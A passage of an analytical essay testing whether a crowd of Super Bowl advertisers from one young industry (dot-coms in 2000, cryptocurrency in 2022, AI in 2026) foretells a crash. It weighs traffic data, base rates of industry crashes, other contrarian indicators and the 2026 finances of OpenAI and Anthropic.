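The percentages mostly reflect how few visitors a site had before. Computer.com had only just opened, whereas Monster, near the bottom of the table, had more visitors than any other job site. Monster chose to publicize its job searches instead. Onrec's *Monster Response From Superbowl Campaign* (2000) reports the company's announcement that people had made 4.4 million searches in 24 hours, up 159%. One person can make many searches, so this figure could rise sharply even if the number of visitors barely changed.

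Jobs.com gained without buying a spot. When it asked visitors which job site's commercial they had liked best, 26% chose Jobs.com's, which was not due to start running until March. Its head of advertising described the competitors' spots as $10 million of free promotion for the whole category. When people confuse the brands in a market, some of the benefit of a company's advertising goes to its rivals.

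LastMinuteTravel.com made the largest traffic claim, 300,000 people a minute, in a release carried by Hospitality Net (2000). People often repeat the figure as 300,000 hits a minute. A hit is a request for a single file, and loading one page with many pictures can produce dozens. At 300,000 people a minute, the site would have passed Monster's two-day total of 414,000 visitors in less than a minute and a half. The number was more likely hits, or a peak that lasted only seconds.

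Salon reported that OurBeginning.com's visitors rose from 362,000 in January to 547,000 in February, then fell below 250,000 in March, too few for Media Metrix to report. The company's public relations firm cited 800,000 registered users instead. First-quarter revenue rose 350%, but the advertising had cost about $5 million, ten times what customers spent. Deseret News had reported before the game that the advertising package would cost about five times the company's 1999 sales.

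A month after the game, an advertising agency surveyed 357 people who had watched most of it, and only 17% could name any dot-com advertiser without a hint. E-Trade did best, at 6%, and nobody named WebMD, AutoTrader, Computer.com, LifeMinders or OurBeginning.com. For a company that had bought its spot to become known before its competitors, this was a more serious failure than the drop in traffic.

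Crowding may be only partly to blame. When only three dot-coms returned in 2001, HotJobs' visitors rose 101% and Monster's 5.3%, according to InternetNews' *Advertisers Touting Super Payoff from Super Bowl*. HotJobs had a larger percentage increase in 2000, although by 2001 it was better known and had less to gain.

### The response in 2026

AI.com's website failed when viewers responded to its spot, as HotJobs's had in 1999. Such a failure shows that more people came than the company had prepared for, but not how many, or whether they tried again later.

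Anthropic had the clearest success. *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (Ariel, 2026), published by the app data company Appfigures, estimates that daily downloads of the Claude app rose from about 62,000 to 225,000, and daily revenue after the app stores' share rose from $270,000 to $545,000. If the campaign caused the whole increase and the increase lasted, the extra revenue would cover the average price of a 30-second spot in about a month. This calculation leaves out the cost of serving the new customers and of the longer pregame commercial.

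The timing makes it hard to credit the broadcast alone for the downloads. They had already reached 116,000 a day in early February, when Anthropic was promoting its ads online, and passed 170,000 on the day of the game. They peaked nine days later, on 17 February. Ariel attributes the late peak to word of mouth and press coverage, plenty of which had come from the quarrel with OpenAI.

Other measures rank the commercials very differently:

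| Measure | Result | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| App downloads, estimated by Appfigures | Claude up 211% from mid-January to the week starting on game day; ChatGPT down 2%, Gemini down 12% | New installations, whatever prompted them |
| Daily users, from BNP Paribas | Claude up 11%, ChatGPT up 2.7%, Gemini up 1.4% | Use by everyone, including existing customers |
| iSpot survey of 500 viewers | Anthropic's spot in the bottom 3% of the past five years | The reaction of a general audience |
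| Kellogg School of Management's annual review | Google's Gemini spot in first place | Judges' opinion of how well a commercial should work |
| Social media mentions, from Sprout Social | Anthropic 6,000, OpenAI 4,800, Gemini 500 | How much people talked, kindly or not |

EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic’s Claude 11%* reports the user figures and a 6.5% rise in visits to Claude's website. Kantrowitz and Swant report the survey and the mentions.

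Anthropic's spot was thus among the least successful with ordinary viewers and the most successful at bringing in customers. Both results can be right, because a company with few users doesn't need most of the audience to like its commercial. If one viewer in a thousand had installed the app, it would have gained about 125,000 downloads, or two days' worth at the January rate. According to Marketing Brew, the social media analytics firm PeakMetrics suggested that the joke worked for fewer viewers than OpenAI's message because they had to know that ads were coming to ChatGPT. The viewers who did know were presumably the ones most likely to be choosing between chatbots.

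Google's Gemini commercial had the opposite result. It won over the judges, but the app's downloads fell and its daily users barely rose. Like Monster in 2000, Google had less to gain from being better known. OpenAI's small gain is also weak evidence about its commercial, because the commercial advertised Codex and these figures track the ChatGPT app.

Viewers again seem to have tired of so many ads from one industry. Meltwater, another firm that monitors social media, found that nearly half of the comments about AI commercials were negative, a much worse reception than the game's ads received overall. Derek Rucker, a marketing professor at Kellogg, told Marketing Brew that this kind of fatigue usually hurts most of the companies in a category.

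It is impossible to tell how long Claude's gain from the game lasted. Its downloads were still above 200,000 a day on 20 February. By 2 March it was the most popular free app in Apple's store, but Fortune (2026) linked that rise to Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI. ChatGPT users who objected to OpenAI's Pentagon contract were posting instructions for switching to Claude.

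## Whether a crowd of advertisers from one industry foretells a crash

Easy money and imitation can fill a broadcast with companies from the same young industry. Premise 3 adds that such a crowd is a sign that prices in that industry have peaked. Apart from the 2000 game, its supporters mainly cite the Super Bowl of 13 February 2022 (the 2022 game), which some marketing experts nicknamed the "Crypto Bowl".

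### The 2022 game and Ameriquest

Cryptocurrencies are digital tokens, such as Bitcoin, that people mostly buy in the hope that the price will rise. Four companies that let people trade them, FTX, Coinbase, Crypto.com and eToro, ran commercials during the 2022 Super Bowl (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023). The research firm MediaRadar put their combined spending at $54 million, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Super Bowl Advertising Will Be Absent This Year* (2023). FTX went bankrupt that November, and the only cryptocurrency commercial during the next Super Bowl came from a Canadian exchange and ran in the Canadian broadcast.

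Bitcoin had already fallen 39% by game day, from a peak of about $69,000 in November 2021 to about $42,000. An investor who waited for the commercials before selling would have sold three months after the peak, but would still have avoided a further fall to less than $17,000 by the end of the year. The dot-coms' commercials aired 40 days before the Nasdaq peaked, so even in the two favorite examples, the crowd of advertisers appeared after the peak in one case and before it in the other.

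Advertising then fell, as prices had. Fortune (2022) cites iSpot data showing that major cryptocurrency companies spent $84.5 million on American television in February 2022 and $36,000 in July. Even so, Mark Evans, who sold the advertising for the 2023 game, said that two cryptocurrency companies had commercials "booked and done" for it and that two others were close to a deal when FTX collapsed, CoinDesk reports. Without that collapse, the 2023 game might also have had four cryptocurrency advertisers, after a year of falling prices. Bitcoin's price nearly doubled between that game and the end of 2023, so anyone who sold in response to a second crowd of advertisers would have sold close to the bottom.

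In a passage that Slashdot quotes, Slate wrote that none of the major cryptocurrency brands had ever returned to the Super Bowl broadcast. Two days later, Coinbase returned with a karaoke commercial during the 2026 game. Bitcoin's price had passed its 2021 peak in 2024.

Ameriquest, the mortgage lender on Slate's list, is only one company, and its timing also fits the rule poorly. It advertised in the 2005 and 2006 games, and anyone who sold American shares on seeing its first commercial would have sold too early. *Super Bowl Indicator and Equity Markets* (Schmidt and Clayton, 2017) lists yearly gains for the S&P 500 in 2005, 2006 and 2007, followed by a 38% loss in 2008.

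### A version of the rule that can fail

*The Super Bowl Test* (2026), published by the property firm Stream Realty, describes a tendency for companies in a technology bubble to buy Super Bowl commercials when the bubble is peaking. An investor needs to know how often a crowd of commercials means that a bubble is peaking. The two rates can differ greatly, just as most people with a fever don't have measles even though measles usually causes a fever.

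The word "crash" needs a definition too. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025), a survey of definitions, points out that some writers identify a bubble by the crash that ends it, which leaves open what a crash is. One answer is a fall of a set size within a set time. A version of premise 3 that could turn out to be wrong might look like this:

- **Crowd:** companies from one new industry buy at least 6% of the national spots in a game.
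- **New industry:** its main product is one that few households used five years earlier.
- **Crash:** prices in the industry fall at least 40% from their highest point after the game.
- **Deadline:** the crash happens before the next Super Bowl.

The 6% threshold is low because a higher one would exclude the cryptocurrency companies. They had four spots in the 2022 game, which was barely 6% of the total if that game had about as many spots as the 2026 game. If the threshold were close to 23%, the share usually given for internet start-ups in the 2000 game, the rule would have only one example.

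The table applies the rule to the games for which someone has counted advertisers from a new industry. It uses the Nasdaq Composite for dot-coms and AI, and Bitcoin for cryptocurrency.

| Game | Industry | Advertisers | A crowd? | A crash before the next game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Dot-coms | 3 | No | No, the index rose 86% in 1999 |
| 2000 | Dot-coms | 17 | Yes | Yes, it fell by more than half |
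| 2001 | Dot-coms | 3 | No | Yes, it fell by about half by September |
| 2022 | Cryptocurrency | 4 | Yes | Yes, Bitcoin fell by about two thirds |
| 2025 | AI | 5 | Yes | No, the index fell 24% by April, then reached new records |

Two of the rule's three warnings were correct, but it did not predict the crash of 2001. The false alarm weakens the argument about 2026 because it concerned the same industry a year earlier.

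Counting only start-ups would remove the rule's 2025 warning, because OpenAI was the only AI start-up among that year's well-known advertisers. But it would also exclude Coinbase, a listed company that had made billions in profit in 2021, and without Coinbase the 2022 game would fall below 6%. Extending the deadline to two years would keep the 2025 warning open until February 2027, but would make the rule much less useful to anyone deciding when to sell. With so few cases, it is always possible to find a definition that fits them all, so the fit is weak evidence that the rule will hold in the next case.

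The AI advertisers at the 2026 game easily qualify as a crowd under these definitions, so the rule predicts that AI shares will fall by at least 40% before the February 2027 Super Bowl.

### Crashes without a crowd, and forgotten crowds

Many industries have crashed without first advertising heavily at the Super Bowl. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) used American share prices from 1926 to 2014 to test the economist Eugene Fama's doubt that anyone can identify a bubble in advance. It found 40 episodes in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the overall market by at least 100 percentage points. If the market rose 20%, for example, an industry had to rise at least 120% to qualify. In 21 of these episodes, the industry's shares then fell by 40% or more from some point in the next two years.

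Fourteen of those 21 crashes came after the first Super Bowl in January 1967. Four were part of the dot-com bubble, which the researchers' narrow categories split into software, hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment. The other ten included restaurants and hotels after 1972, oil and gas after 1980, steel after 2007 and coal after 2008. Coal shares lost 74%. None of the commentators on the 2026 game mentions many Super Bowl ads from the industry before any of these ten crashes, and a coal company seems unlikely to buy one. A lack of Super Bowl ads would therefore have been a poor reason to think an industry's shares were safe.

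Crowds of advertisers that weren't followed by a crash are harder to find because there is little reason to write about them. The 2023 game had several advertisers from each of a number of industries, including carmakers, streaming services and alcohol companies. Fortune (2023) reports that Heineken, Diageo, Rémy Martin and Molson Coors advertised because Anheuser-Busch had given up its exclusive right to advertise alcohol. These were established industries, so they don't count against the rule as written, but the alcohol ads show that competitors can arrive together simply because of a change in a contract.

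People cite only the cases where a crash followed. In February 2023, after FTX had gone bankrupt, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) compared the fall of the cryptocurrency advertisers to that of Pets.com and the other dot-coms. If Bitcoin had doubled in 2022, people would probably have forgotten the four cryptocurrency commercials.

Brent Donnelly, a trader who has tested several signs of this kind, writes in Advisor Perspectives' *The Magazine Cover Jinx* (2024) that traders remember when a sign works and forget when it doesn't. He adds that anyone who already thinks AI is a bubble will find hints of overconfidence everywhere. To illustrate this, he includes a chart that matches the stock market to major events in the Beatles' career.

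Since 1967, 13 of the industries that Greenwood and colleagues identified rose steeply and did not crash within two years. If none of them crowded a Super Bowl with ads, the rule has a perfect record among the industries identified, but the dot-coms are its only success. A single forgotten case among the 13 would make the record one success and one failure, no better than a coin toss. Checking would require a list of advertisers for every game since 1967, sorted by industry, and none of the commentators offers one.

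### Starting from a base rate

Greenwood and colleagues found that an American industry picked at random had a 14% chance of a crash in any two-year period. This is the base rate, or how often crashes happen regardless of any warning sign. The chance rose to 20% for industries whose shares had beaten the market by 50 percentage points in two years, 53% after 100 points and 80% after 150 points, though the last figure comes from only 15 episodes. Among foreign industries, the chance also increased with the size of the rise, but less steeply, and a crash followed half of the 107 rises of at least 100 points.

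Bayes' rule shows how much a sign should change the probability of a crash. The calculation requires the base rate of crashes, how often the sign appears before a crash, and how often it appears when no crash is coming.

Of 100 industries that have beaten the market by 100 percentage points, about 53 will crash and 47 won't. Suppose that a fifth of the industries heading for a crash crowd the Super Bowl with ads first, and that a tenth of the others do too. About 10.6 of the crowds would then precede a crash and 4.7 would not. The probability of a crash after a crowd would be 10.6 out of 15.3, or 69%, up from 53% before taking the ads into account.

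Those two frequencies are invented, because nobody has measured them. Only their ratio affects the answer, and the table shows the result if crowds are twice or five times as common before a crash as at other times.

| Industry's gain over the market in two years | Base rate of a crash | After a crowd, if twice as common | After a crowd, if five times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 14% | 25% | 45% |
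| At least 50 points | 20% | 33% | 56% |
| At least 100 points | 53% | 69% | 85% |
| At least 150 points | 80% | 89% | 95% |

With a ratio of two, the probability of a crash depends more on how far an industry's prices have already risen than on whether it crowds the Super Bowl. An industry that has risen only moderately will probably not crash within two years even if it crowds the game, and one that has risen by 150 points probably will, whether it advertises or not. A crash before the next game would be less likely in both cases.

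The examples of 2000 and 2022 are weak evidence of the true ratio, because both industries had already risen enormously. Software shares met the researchers' 100-point test in March 1999, ten months before the 2000 game. Bitcoin had roughly quadrupled in the two years before the 2022 game. If 80% of such industries crash regardless of advertising, two picked at random will both crash 64% of the time. If 53% do, both will crash 28% of the time. A 40% fall is also a weak test for Bitcoin, which had fallen by more than that in 2018, 2020 and 2021.

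A crash followed 21 of 40 steep rises, or 53%. Adding the dot-com and cryptocurrency crowds as two more cases that ended in a crash would raise the estimate only to 23 in 42, or 55%, and even that counts the dot-coms twice, because they are already among the 40. An investor who suspected that crowded industries were different might give the base rate the weight of only ten cases. The two crashes would then raise the estimate from 53% to 61%, and the false alarm of 2025 would lower it to 56%.

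Even before considering base rates, two crashes after two crowds of advertisers are too few to distinguish a nearly infallible sign from a fairly poor one. If crowds led to a crash only 22% of the time, two out of two would still happen about one time in 20.

The research also shows that betting on a crash can lose money even when the crash comes. In the 21 episodes that ended in a crash, prices peaked on average six months after the industry first met the test, and rose another 30% in the meantime. In nine of the 21, the crash began within three months, and the shares lost an average of 41% in the first year. In the other 12, they were up an average of 22% after a year. Someone betting against one of those 12 industries could have run out of money before the crash came.

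Fama was largely right about average returns. Across all 40 episodes, the industries returned an average of 7% over the next year and 0% over two years, about the same as the market. Some kept rising for years. Health care shares, for example, more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then gained over 65% a year for another three years.

### Magazine covers

Funk and Smith mention two other contrarian indicators with larger samples. For one of them, Citi analysts Gregory Marks and Donnelly searched covers of The Economist since 1998 for emotional or exaggerated pictures of a market. Yardeni QuickTakes' *The Front Cover Curse* reports that they chose 44 covers, and that a year later the market had moved against the cover 68% of the time.

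That is 30 covers out of 44. A fair coin would do as well only about 1% of the time, but a coin may be the wrong comparison, because most markets rise in most years and most of the covers were bearish (39, against 23 bullish, in Donnelly's updated count). If every market had risen as often as the S&P 500, which was up in 74% of the years from 1967 to 2016, betting against all 62 covers would have won about 56% of the time even if the covers contained no information. A success rate of 65% or 68% is still better than that, but by much less than it is better than a coin's 50%.

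The analysts also had to decide which covers counted and what they meant. An Economist columnist raised this problem in a reply that MoneyWeek's *The Economist* summarizes. For example, the analysts had treated a cover opposing Scottish independence as a bearish view of British shares. The columnist added that some covers, such as those doubting the technology boom, had been right but more than a year early. Donnelly has since followed new covers as they appear, which is a fairer test because he can't know the outcome when he chooses them. He reports a success rate of around 65% before and after the original study, although he concedes that the indicator had not done well recently.

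Magazine covers about single companies give a less dramatic result. Arnold, Earl and North (2007) studied 549 cover stories from Business Week, Fortune and Forbes in *Are Cover Stories Effective Contrarian Indicators?* Companies with flattering covers had beaten the market by an average of 28 percentage points in the year before publication. In the year after, they beat it by about six points, and the difference between each company and another of similar size in the same industry was too small to distinguish from chance. Unusually good performance gave way to ordinary performance, not to a collapse. Something similar may happen to an industry that has done well enough to buy many Super Bowl ads.

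### Time's person of the year

Funk and Smith's other example is Time's person of the year, which has a more impressive percentage but a much smaller sample. They write that when Time chose a chief executive or a business trend, the associated shares were lower a year later in seven of eight cases. Time chose the "Architects of AI" for 2025.

The claim seems to be a distorted version of another count by Donnelly. 羅 (2025), in the Taiwanese financial site Anue, reports Donnelly's finding that only 13% of these choices had beaten the market after one year, and 25% after two. Thirteen percent is about one in eight, so the two counts probably cover the same cases. But a share can trail the market and still rise, as when it gains 10% while the market gains 15%. Donnelly names Andy Grove of the chipmaker Intel, whom Time chose in 1997, as the exception.

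Eight cases must also span a long period. Advisor Perspectives' *The 1999 and 2025 Rhyme* (2025) counts only four business-related choices in the last 26 years, and one honored people who had exposed accounting fraud.

A coin has a 3.5% chance of landing on the predicted side at least seven times out of eight. Investors have tried many signs, and people write about the ones that seem to work. If investors test 20 signs that are no better than a coin toss, the chance that at least one does this well is about 51%.

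According to 羅, the money manager Barry Ritholtz applies the magazine curse only when three conditions hold: the publication is a general one, the public already knows the theme well, and prices have already risen a great deal. The Super Bowl clearly meets the first two conditions. Greenwood and colleagues found evidence for the third, which an investor can check from prices alone.

### The winning-team rule

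An older rule about the Super Bowl shows that a meaningless pattern can have an impressive record. In 1978, the sportswriter Leonard Koppett noticed that American shares had risen in every year when a team from the original National Football League won, and fallen whenever the winner came from its former rival, the American Football League. He offered the rule as a joke about misusing statistics.

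*An Examination of the Super Bowl Stock Market Predictor* (Krueger and Kennedy, 1990) showed that an investor who followed the joke rule based on Super Bowl results would have clearly outperformed the market. By then the rule had been right in 20 of 22 years. Coin flips would do that well about once in 16,500 attempts. The advertising rule has a much shorter record, with two successes and perhaps one failure.

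Crossing Wall Street's *The Super Bowl Indicator Has Failed Recently* explains that the indicator seemed to work because shares usually rise and the old league's teams usually won. Schmidt and Clayton extended the record to 50 games and found that the rule had correctly predicted the direction of the S&P 500 in 37 of those years. The index also rose in 37 of the 50 years, so predicting a rise every January would have done just as well. The rule predicted a rise in 2000 and 2008, when a warning would have been most valuable.

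The rule's success faded once it became famous. In research described by Alpha Architect (2013), Born and Acherqui found that it had almost no ability to predict the market after Krueger and Kennedy's article appeared. From 1988 to 2012, following the rule returned 3.95% a year, compared with 7.06% for holding the S&P 500.

The two Super Bowl rules contradicted each other in 2026. Seattle won the game, and Schmidt and Clayton count Seattle among the teams whose victory predicts a rise in the stock market.

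The advertising rule deserves more initial trust than Koppett's, because investors' money pays for unprofitable companies' commercials, whereas a football score has no plausible effect on share prices. A plausible cause makes a rule worth testing but doesn't show that it works.

### The commercials as a symptom of easy money

Premise 3 is most defensible without a prediction of when the crash will come. Tech Brew concluded from the 2022 game that the Super Bowl is a lagging indicator of an industry's health, meaning it reflects existing conditions. Stream Realty concedes that the pattern may partly be a story people tell afterward, and that bubbles are very hard to time. On this view, the commercials show that investors have been giving out money too freely, and a crash will come at some point once they stop.

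The cryptocurrency ads fit this defense better than the original rule. The companies bought them with money from the boom, ran them after prices had started to fall, and were ready to buy more a year later. But the defense weakens the argument's conclusion, because a crowd that can appear before the peak, after it or a year into the decline gives no grounds for saying that a bubble is "about to" burst.

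Stream Realty tries to defend part of the warning by asking why an AI company would want so broad an audience. It sees only two possible reasons. Either the company is preparing to sell shares to the public, or it already has and now needs small investors because the large ones won't pay any more. But the company could also be looking for customers. Anthropic's app gained many users around the time of its commercial, and Google and Amazon sell AI products to households that watch football.

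If easy money is the real danger, an investor can measure it more directly. Greenwood and colleagues compared the steep rises that ended in a crash with those that didn't. Before a crash, share prices tended to be more volatile and to have risen more abruptly, young companies had outperformed older ones, and more companies had issued new shares. In March 1999, 48% of software companies had gone public or issued a substantial amount of new stock within the past year. Among American industries, sales growth did not help distinguish the rises that ended in a crash from those that didn't.

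A crowd of commercials from one industry would add to these measures only if it contained information they miss, and nobody has tested whether it does. The measures rely on listed shares, so in February 2026 they could not cover Anthropic or OpenAI, which had none.

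## How the AI advertisers' finances compare, and what has happened since

Premise 4 is that the AI advertisers share the dot-coms' weaknesses. The dot-coms' main weakness was that they spent much more than their customers paid them and needed new investors to make up the difference. In late 2026 this is also true of OpenAI, much less true of Anthropic, and not true of Google, Amazon or Meta, which earn large profits from older businesses. The evidence so far is against the argument's conclusion that a bubble was about to burst. On 4 December 2026 the Nasdaq Composite was well below its autumn record but 5% higher than just before the 2026 game.

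### The cost of a spot

Some dot-coms spent a large part of their money on the 2000 game. Epidemic.com paid $1.6 million of the $7.6 million it had raised. Computer.com spent $3.5 million on airtime, about 50% to 60% of its capital, with estimates of that capital ranging from $5.8 million to about $7 million.

Genspark, one of the smaller AI start-ups advertising in the 2026 game, raised $300 million in January 2026. An $8 million spot would be less than 3% of that, or about 5% if it aired twice, as iSpot expected. AI.com's owner paid far less for airtime than for the web address.

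The expense was trivial for the two largest start-ups. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). A minute of airtime cost about $16 million, which is roughly what OpenAI spent every four hours. Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), which cites the company's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's spot during the game cost about as much as the company took in every 15 hours.

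| Company | Airtime | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer.com | $3.5 million for three spots | $5.8 million to $7 million raised | 50–60% |
| Epidemic.com | $1.6 million | $7.6 million raised | 21% |
| Pets.com | About $2.2 million | $30.2 million in cash at the start of 2000 | 7% |
| Genspark | $8 million, or $16 million for two airings | $300 million raised in January 2026 | 3–5% |
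| Anthropic | $8 million, without the pregame spot | $4.6 billion of revenue in 2025 | 0.2% |
| OpenAI | $16 million | $34 billion of spending in 2025 | 0.05% |

These ratios show that no large AI advertiser risked the company on a commercial, as Computer.com did. But they are a poor guide to which companies will survive, as they were in 2000. The $2.2 million Pets.com spent on the Super Bowl would have covered only about eight days of its losses that spring. It closed because of its other spending, and Funk and Smith's case against the AI companies is also about spending on things other than Super Bowl commercials.

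### Losses and revenue

Funk and Smith contrast Amazon and OpenAI by the size of their losses. Amazon had lost a total of $3 billion by the time it became profitable in 2004, its tenth year. They put OpenAI's loss at $11.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone, an estimate analysts derived from Microsoft's accounts. They also cite OpenAI's own forecast of $115 billion in cumulative losses by 2029, which they expect to be too low.

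The quarterly estimate of $11.5 billion looks high next to the annual figures. OpenAI's spending exceeded its revenue by $21 billion in all of 2025, so either more than half of that gap arose in one quarter or the estimate includes something other than running costs. But later results support the general point. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports operating losses of $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $10.9 billion in the third. An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed revenue. OpenAI lost seven times as much in those six months as Amazon did in its first nine years. At the third-quarter rate, it would lose another $115 billion in about two years and eight months.

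OpenAI is also a much bigger business than Amazon was, so it is fairer to compare what each company spent per dollar of revenue.

| Company and period | Revenue | Loss | Spent per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets.com, October to December 1999 | $5.2 million | $42.4 million | $9.15 |
| Pets.com, April to June 2000 | $8.8 million | $24.1 million | $3.74 |
| Amazon, 2000 | $2.8 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.51 |
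| OpenAI, 2025 | $13 billion | $21 billion | $2.62 |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | $2.09 |
| Anthropic, one quarter of 2026 | $11.5 billion | Roughly $0.5 billion | About $1.04 |

By this measure, OpenAI falls between Pets.com and Amazon. It is in a worse position than Amazon was in 2000, when Amazon's losses peaked. Funk and Smith's contrast therefore still holds after adjusting for size, but is much smaller.

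The third-quarter revenue figure comes from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability". A later article, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), puts the operating loss for the last quarter at $13.5 billion instead of $10.9 billion. The smaller figure may leave out some costs, since Dina's headline refers to adjusted losses. The larger figure would mean that OpenAI spent $2.35 for every dollar of revenue.

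Anthropic's loss in the table is a rough estimate. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) says that OpenAI's operating losses were nearly 24 times Anthropic's. If both losses are for the same quarter, Anthropic lost about half a billion dollars.

Funk and Smith also argued that AI companies lose more money the more customers they have. OpenAI's revenue grew by about $3.3 billion, or around 50%, between the second and third quarters, while its operating loss grew by $0.8 billion. Its costs therefore rose by about $4.1 billion, or $1.24 for every extra dollar of revenue. This fits their argument, but those costs include developing new models as well as running the existing ones for customers, so a company can make money on every customer and still lose money overall.

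Anthropic is the better counterexample to Funk and Smith's claim that customers would never pay enough to cover the costs. Its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, and in one quarter of 2026 it took in two and a half times as much as in all of 2025. Its losses seem small relative to its sales, whereas growth of that size should have produced enormous losses if Funk and Smith had been right. Landymore attributes the difference to a leaner operation and to Anthropic's hold on business customers, especially through its coding tools.

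OpenAI's growth has stalled. The company ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Annualized revenue is an estimate of a year's revenue based on recent sales. OpenAI calculates it from active subscriptions and a projection of how much customers will use its products, so the figure can be too optimistic. In October, OpenAI gave investors a figure $20 billion lower than it had a month earlier. Insiders blame the latest stall on customers who haven't increased their spending and on a weak response to GPT-6.2, its newest model.

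OpenAI's advertising business, which Anthropic mocked in its Super Bowl commercials, is still small. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, and by August they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, or 2% of the annualized revenue the company reported in the autumn.

### Running out of cash

A company fails when it can't pay its bills, whatever its shares are worth. Pets.com announced its closure 282 days after the 2000 Super Bowl. Anthropic set the price for its stock market debut, the largest on record, on 18 November 2026, 283 days after that year's game.

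The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) reports that strong demand let Anthropic sell about 19% more shares in its IPO than planned, at $83 each instead of the $70 to $78 it first proposed. It had sold still more by the time the offering closed. Including a private sale of shares, it raised about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

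Anthropic plans to spend far more than it does now, so this money will last far less than the decades it would cover if losses stayed at half a billion dollars a quarter. PYMNTS' headline puts the cost of Anthropic's ambitions at $518 billion, more than four times what it has just raised. But the company is in no danger of going out of business, as Pets.com did, within the next few months.

OpenAI is finding it harder to raise money. Radar Digital reported on 2 December that OpenAI had about $11 billion of the $20 billion it was seeking, and that it had postponed its own stock market listing to 2027. The full $20 billion would cover less than six months of operating losses at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI also has money from earlier rounds, so this doesn't show when it would run out. But it depends on raising new money, the same kind of dependence that caused Pets.com to fail. Of the AI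 advertisers, OpenAI fits premise 4 best.

One large difference from 2000 was that investors were choosing between AI companies and had not abandoned the whole industry. Internet companies that wanted to go public in late 2000 found almost no buyers. In November 2026 investors were nervous about AI but still gave Anthropic more money than any company had ever raised in an initial public offering.

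Genspark and AI.com don't publish accounts, so outsiders can't work out how long their money will last. Of the AI advertisers, they are the most similar to the dot-coms in age and size, so they are the first places to look for a failure like Epidemic.com's. If they failed, it would have little effect on AI shares in general.

### Paying too much for the shares

A company with plenty of cash can still be a bad investment. In November, public investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, more than four times its February valuation of $350 billion, though some had expected $2 trillion.

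If investors want a 10% annual return, as in the earlier example of a bubble, a company whose profits never grow must earn $150 billion a year to be worth $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's revenue was running at $46 billion a year, so buyers are paying for growth. Suppose Anthropic earns nothing for its owners for five years and then settles at a steady profit. For investors to have earned 10% a year by then, the company must be worth $2.4 trillion, which requires annual profits of about $242 billion. If it keeps 30 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit, it needs revenue of about $805 billion, more than 17 times the current rate. Revenue would have to grow by 77% a year for five years.

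Slower growth would be enough if profits continued to rise after the fifth year, and Anthropic's revenue has recently grown much faster than 77%. But few companies of its size have kept up such a pace. The Business Times notes that investors had questioned whether Anthropic could sustain its growth as competition increased.

Relative to revenue, the AI companies' valuations are within the range seen in 2000. Anthropic is valued at about 33 times its annualized revenue, and OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its own. At its peak, the email reminder service LifeMinders was worth 43 times its revenue for 2000. The AI companies' somewhat lower multiples offer little reassurance, because LifeMinders later sold itself for 3% of that peak value.

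### Data centers that don't pay

The incumbents face a different risk. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can easily afford Super Bowl spots, but their spending on data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, strains even their finances. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) state that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and would spend roughly twice that in 2026. They warn that these companies "risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow commensurately".

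Wachter and Wachter treat the spending as evidence of what the companies expect. They model an economy with occasional booms in productivity (output per hour of work) and calculate how big a boom would justify the investment forecast through 2027. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) summarizes their finding that productivity may have to nearly triple, or the spending could become the largest misuse of capital in history.

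The companies' managers know more about demand for AI than outsiders do, so their willingness to spend is some evidence that the demand will come. But each company may also be building data centers for fear of falling behind a rival, just as competing start-ups may all buy commercials that cancel each other out. In that case the industry would have too many data centers even though every company had acted sensibly.

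Suppliers are exposed to the start-ups' troubles too. Oracle, an older software company, signed a $300 billion data center contract with OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI would need all its revenue for six years, at the current rate, to pay for it. When news of OpenAI's flat revenue came out on 4 December, Oracle's shares fell 9.5%, to their lowest level in more than three years. CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, fell 12.2%, as Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink* reports. Neither company was among the AI advertisers in the 2026 game.

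Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% the same day. Some of the shares that fell most belonged to companies that had not advertised, so an investor who avoided only the advertisers could still have held them.

### The Nasdaq since the game

The Nasdaq Composite closed at 23,031.24 on 6 February 2026, the last session before the game, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). Technology shares had swung sharply that week, as they had before the 2000 game, but the market followed a different course after each game.

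| Time after the game | 2000 | Change since the eve of the game | 2026 | Change since the eve of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four to six weeks | 5,048.62 on 10 March | +30% | 22,695.95 on 9 March | -1% |
| Seven and a half months | About 3,900 on 13 September | 0% | 27,122.09 on 21 September | +18% |
| Ten to eleven months | 2,470.52 on 29 December | -36% | 24,186.78 on 4 December | +5% |

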